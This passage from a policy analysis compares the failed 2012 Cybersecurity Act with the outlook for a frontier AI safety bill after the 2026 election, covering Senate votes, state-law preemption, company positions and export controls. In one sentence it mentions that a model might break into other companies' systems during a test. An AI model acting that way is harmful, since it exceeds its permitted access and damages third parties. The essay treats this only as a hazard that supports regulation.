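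These arguments rest on insurance, state data laws, company practice and the NIST framework, not on the Senate's 2012 votes. The writers therefore do not make the comparison that follows, although some of them supply facts for it.

| Factor | 2012 | Early December 2026 | Similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloture | Majority needed seven Republicans | Incoming majority needs four | Yes, though the gap is smaller |
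| President | Wanted binding standards | Prefers voluntary measures | No |
| What sponsors can offer companies | Liability protection | Preemption of state laws | Partly |
| Companies covered | Owners in many sectors | A small group of developers | No |
| Companies in favour | Mostly technology firms the bill exempted | Some of the firms a bill would regulate | Partly |
| If Congress does nothing | Mostly voluntary measures | Voluntary measures and state laws | No |
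| Public concern | Won the sponsors no votes | A major election issue | No |
| Incidents | Did not persuade the Senate | Probably influenced the White House | Partly |

### Votes in the Senate

Five Republicans voted for cloture in August 2012. The same number would be enough in 2027 if all 56 Democrats in the majority also voted yes, but five Democrats besides Reid voted no in 2012. With the same defections from both parties, an AI bill would get 56 votes, four short of the 60 needed.

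Not all Republicans are hostile to AI legislation. Ted Cruz of Texas, the outgoing chairman of the Commerce Committee, was trying to write a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but their talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In November he said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In 2012, by comparison, McCain's group offered a rival bill with no security standards.

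The dispute over amendments could also return. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the candidates for majority leader about AI's effects on jobs, energy bills and farmers' water as well as the risk of a catastrophe. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals ranging from taxing data centres to banning superintelligence. Senators could try to attach any of these to a frontier safety bill.

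A proposed Senate rule could avoid such delays by giving some bipartisan bills faster consideration after committee approval. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* reports that Chris Van Hollen of Maryland endorsed the rule while running for majority leader. But a bill would need a two-thirds vote to pass this way, more than cloture requires, and Van Hollen lost to Chuck Schumer on 1 December.

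### A president who opposes mandates

Obama wanted binding standards and issued his executive order because Congress would not pass them. Trump chose voluntary measures while his own party controlled both chambers. He could therefore veto a Democratic AI bill even if it won cloture, which was not a risk for the Cybersecurity Act under Obama.

Trump's position may not be fixed. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator who wants to ban superintelligent AI, thinks Trump might be persuadable on safety because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). This is thin evidence that Trump would support a bill, but his support would help more than Obama's did, because many Republican senators would probably follow him, whereas few had a political reason to follow Obama in an election year. If Trump endorsed a bill, the 60-vote threshold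 might no longer be the main obstacle.

### What each side can trade

In 2012, sponsors offered companies protection from lawsuits. Sponsors of a frontier AI bill can offer preemption of state AI laws, which companies are less likely to get without accepting safety rules than lawsuit protection was in 2012. The House had already passed immunity for information sharing by itself in 2012, whereas the Senate almost unanimously rejected a freeze on state AI laws in 2025. In the earlier hypothetical case, a company did better by opposing a package if it had more than a one-in-three chance of getting the benefit alone. The chance that Congress will pass preemption alone looks lower than that.

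The White House can give companies some relief by pressing individual states, as it did in Utah. Keith reports that Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in the next session, so that relief may be temporary.

The federal bill's sponsors have also been reducing what they offer companies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he still called it "net-negative as written" because it would displace so many state laws. After the sponsors narrowed that clause, he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's floor would go further. Each change pleases safety advocates and state legislators but makes the bill less valuable to companies.

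Suppose full preemption is worth $3 million a year to a developer and the federal rules cost it $2 million, so it gains $1 million from the package. If a floor cuts the value of preemption to $1 million, the developer loses $1 million by accepting, and it should oppose the package even if it has no chance of getting preemption alone. But the federal rules would cost less for a developer that already has to follow similar state laws.

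Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that under OpenAI's blueprint Congress could preempt state laws immediately, while methods for testing models would take years to develop. Congress also gave companies what they wanted first in 2015, but the information-sharing law left existing security rules in place, whereas preemption could remove existing state rules.

The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for the rules on minimum safety frameworks and for licensing verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). CISA has spent more than four years on its incident-reporting rule, which gives reason to doubt that such deadlines will be met. Congress could protect the public against a similar delay by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules take effect.

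### State laws already in force

After the Chamber helped block the July bill, most infrastructure owners were left with voluntary standards, which is what the Chamber wanted. An AI company that blocks a federal bill today is still subject to state laws such as California's, which is already in force and carries penalties.

More states may follow. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. A company that wants one national rule therefore needs Congress to act, while supporters of regulation can more easily wait for a bill they like. Delay helped the opponents of regulation in 2012, so this change is the strongest reason to doubt that an AI bill will fail the same way.

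State laws are an imperfect fallback for supporters of regulation if Congress does nothing. A state cannot easily test a model against classified intelligence, as the NSA can, and Trump's task force may challenge the state's law in court.

### A handful of companies

The Cybersecurity Act dealt with banks, pipelines and city waterworks, whose owners had different equipment, budgets and regulators. Khan counts roughly five frontier AI labs. With so few, inspectors could examine each one closely, and she suggests government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. Congress could also set a single minimum standard for all the labs.

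A law aimed at a few companies can also miss one of them. The FRONTIER Act puts a developer in its top tier only if it has both high revenue and high spending. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and so avoid continuous assessment by a verifier. He would require only one of the two conditions.

A bill that regulates only a few companies can still face strong opposition, because five rich companies can coordinate more easily than thousands of utilities and each has more at stake. However, the warnings about small businesses that filled the Chamber's letters are harder to make against a bill whose main duties fall on developers that have spent at least $1 billion.

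### Companies that ask for rules

Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle supported the February bill, which exempted their products. In 2026, some AI companies are asking for a law that would regulate them. OpenAI's blueprint calls for mandatory government evaluation before a model's release, although the evaluator could not block it. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, according to Khan. Both companies also endorsed the Illinois audit law (Beier and MacCarthy, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, 2026).

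This support is worth more than Microsoft's was, because these companies would have to bear the costs themselves. But they may withdraw it once a particular bill is drafted. The Chamber recommended market incentives in 2011 and still fought a bill that offered them. A large developer may also favour rules that hamper its smaller rivals. Khan compares the proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to enter the frontier tier. Senators could test a company's support by asking whether it would accept specific clauses on penalties, audits and preemption.

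### Developers can create the hazard

An infrastructure owner is usually the victim of somebody else's attack, and the February bill would have required likely victims to spend money protecting other people. An AI developer can create the danger itself, by building a model that helps attackers or one that breaks into other companies' systems during a test. This makes the case for regulating AI developers stronger, just as safety rules for a drug company are easier to justify than a rule making shopkeepers pay to deter burglars.

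### Developers know more than the government

In 2012 officials had secret intelligence about attackers that companies wanted to see. With frontier AI, the developers have more of the important information. Khan notes that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' experts. The government can't set sensible limits without learning from the companies. A duty to report incidents and open models to testing would therefore be more useful as a first step for AI than for water utilities.

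### Public concern and the effect of incidents

The November 2012 election gained the cybersecurity sponsors no additional votes in the Senate. Many voters in the 2026 election said AI had influenced their choice, which has given senators a stronger political reason to act. But voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring, and Congress could respond to that pressure without addressing frontier safety.

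Distrust of government could also help opponents, as doubts about DHS did. Liu cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

Incidents have so far moved the executive branch faster than Congress in both fields. After the Colonial attack, DHS issued emergency rules for pipelines well before Congress passed a reporting requirement. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in the administration's attitude to AI after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Officials had dismissed national security concerns for months, but Trump signed the order in June. A demonstration of a model's abilities apparently influenced them before any disaster, whereas Panetta's warnings about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" had not persuaded the Senate.

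The White House accord came two months after news of the attack on Hugging Face, though that doesn't prove the attack caused it. On 18 November Schumer asked the administration to investigate recent nationwide technology outages, according to IBTimes UK. If investigators traced a nationwide outage to an AI system, Congress might react more strongly than it did to Shamoon. Congress's record on cybersecurity suggests it would start by requiring incident reports.

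### Is the 2026 order voluntary in name only?

The Chamber said the July bill's standards were mandates in disguise. That charge is even weaker against the text of the 2026 order, which has no counterpart to the bill's clause on mandatory adoption and rules out using its review framework as a licensing system. Unlike electricity companies and banks in 2012, frontier developers also have no specialist federal regulator that could turn the framework into binding rules.

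The charge is more plausible as a description of how the government can behave. Beier and MacCarthy write that the administration used export controls to impose a "kill switch" in what they call the Mythos-Fable situation, named after two of Anthropic's models. They call the result a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system". If officials can restrict a model through export controls, a developer may not feel free to refuse when they invite it to submit its next one for review. Federal purchasing could add to the pressure, since a company that wants contracts will not want to displease the government.

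This pressure comes from powers the government had before the order, so Trump could revoke the order without removing the pressure. It also gives companies a reason to want legislation. In 2012 an infrastructure owner could escape federal standards by helping to defeat the bill, but a developer that helps defeat an AI bill could still face export controls. The FRONTIER Act would at least let the developer challenge an emergency order in court. Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to hold export controls to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation so that officials can't use them to bypass the new law.

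### What one case can predict

The 2012 case is most useful as a lesson about concessions. Lieberman and his colleagues gave up mandatory standards and still fell eight votes short. Sponsors of AI bills who are considering making audits or safety standards voluntary should first find out which senators would change their votes in return.

The later history is also relevant to bills that leave important definitions to an agency. Khan observes that four years after Congress passed the cyber incident-reporting law, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. Without strict minimum requirements, a developer could set itself easy targets, as Port Ellery could with its NIST profile. The case provides almost no evidence about limits based on computing power or emergency orders to suspend a model, because neither 2012 bill had anything like them.

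One failure should change a forecast only a little. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about how often Congress blocks bills of this kind treats every failure rate from zero to 100 percent as equally likely. The forecaster would start with a 50 percent chance that the next bill fails, and would raise it to about 67 percent after seeing one bill fail. If the AI bill is different enough that 2012 should count as only a fraction *w* of a case, the estimate is (1 + *w*)/(2 + *w*), or 60 percent when *w* is one half.

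The August and November 2012 votes should count as one case, because nearly the same senators voted on the same bill. People remember the Cybersecurity Act partly because it failed, so choosing it as the precedent biases the forecast towards failure. Most bills in Congress fail, which is a better reason for pessimism.

The July bill is only one case, but it shows that offering voluntary standards and liability protection does not always win over business opponents. It can't show how often that offer would fail, or what companies would do if defeating a federal bill left them subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois.
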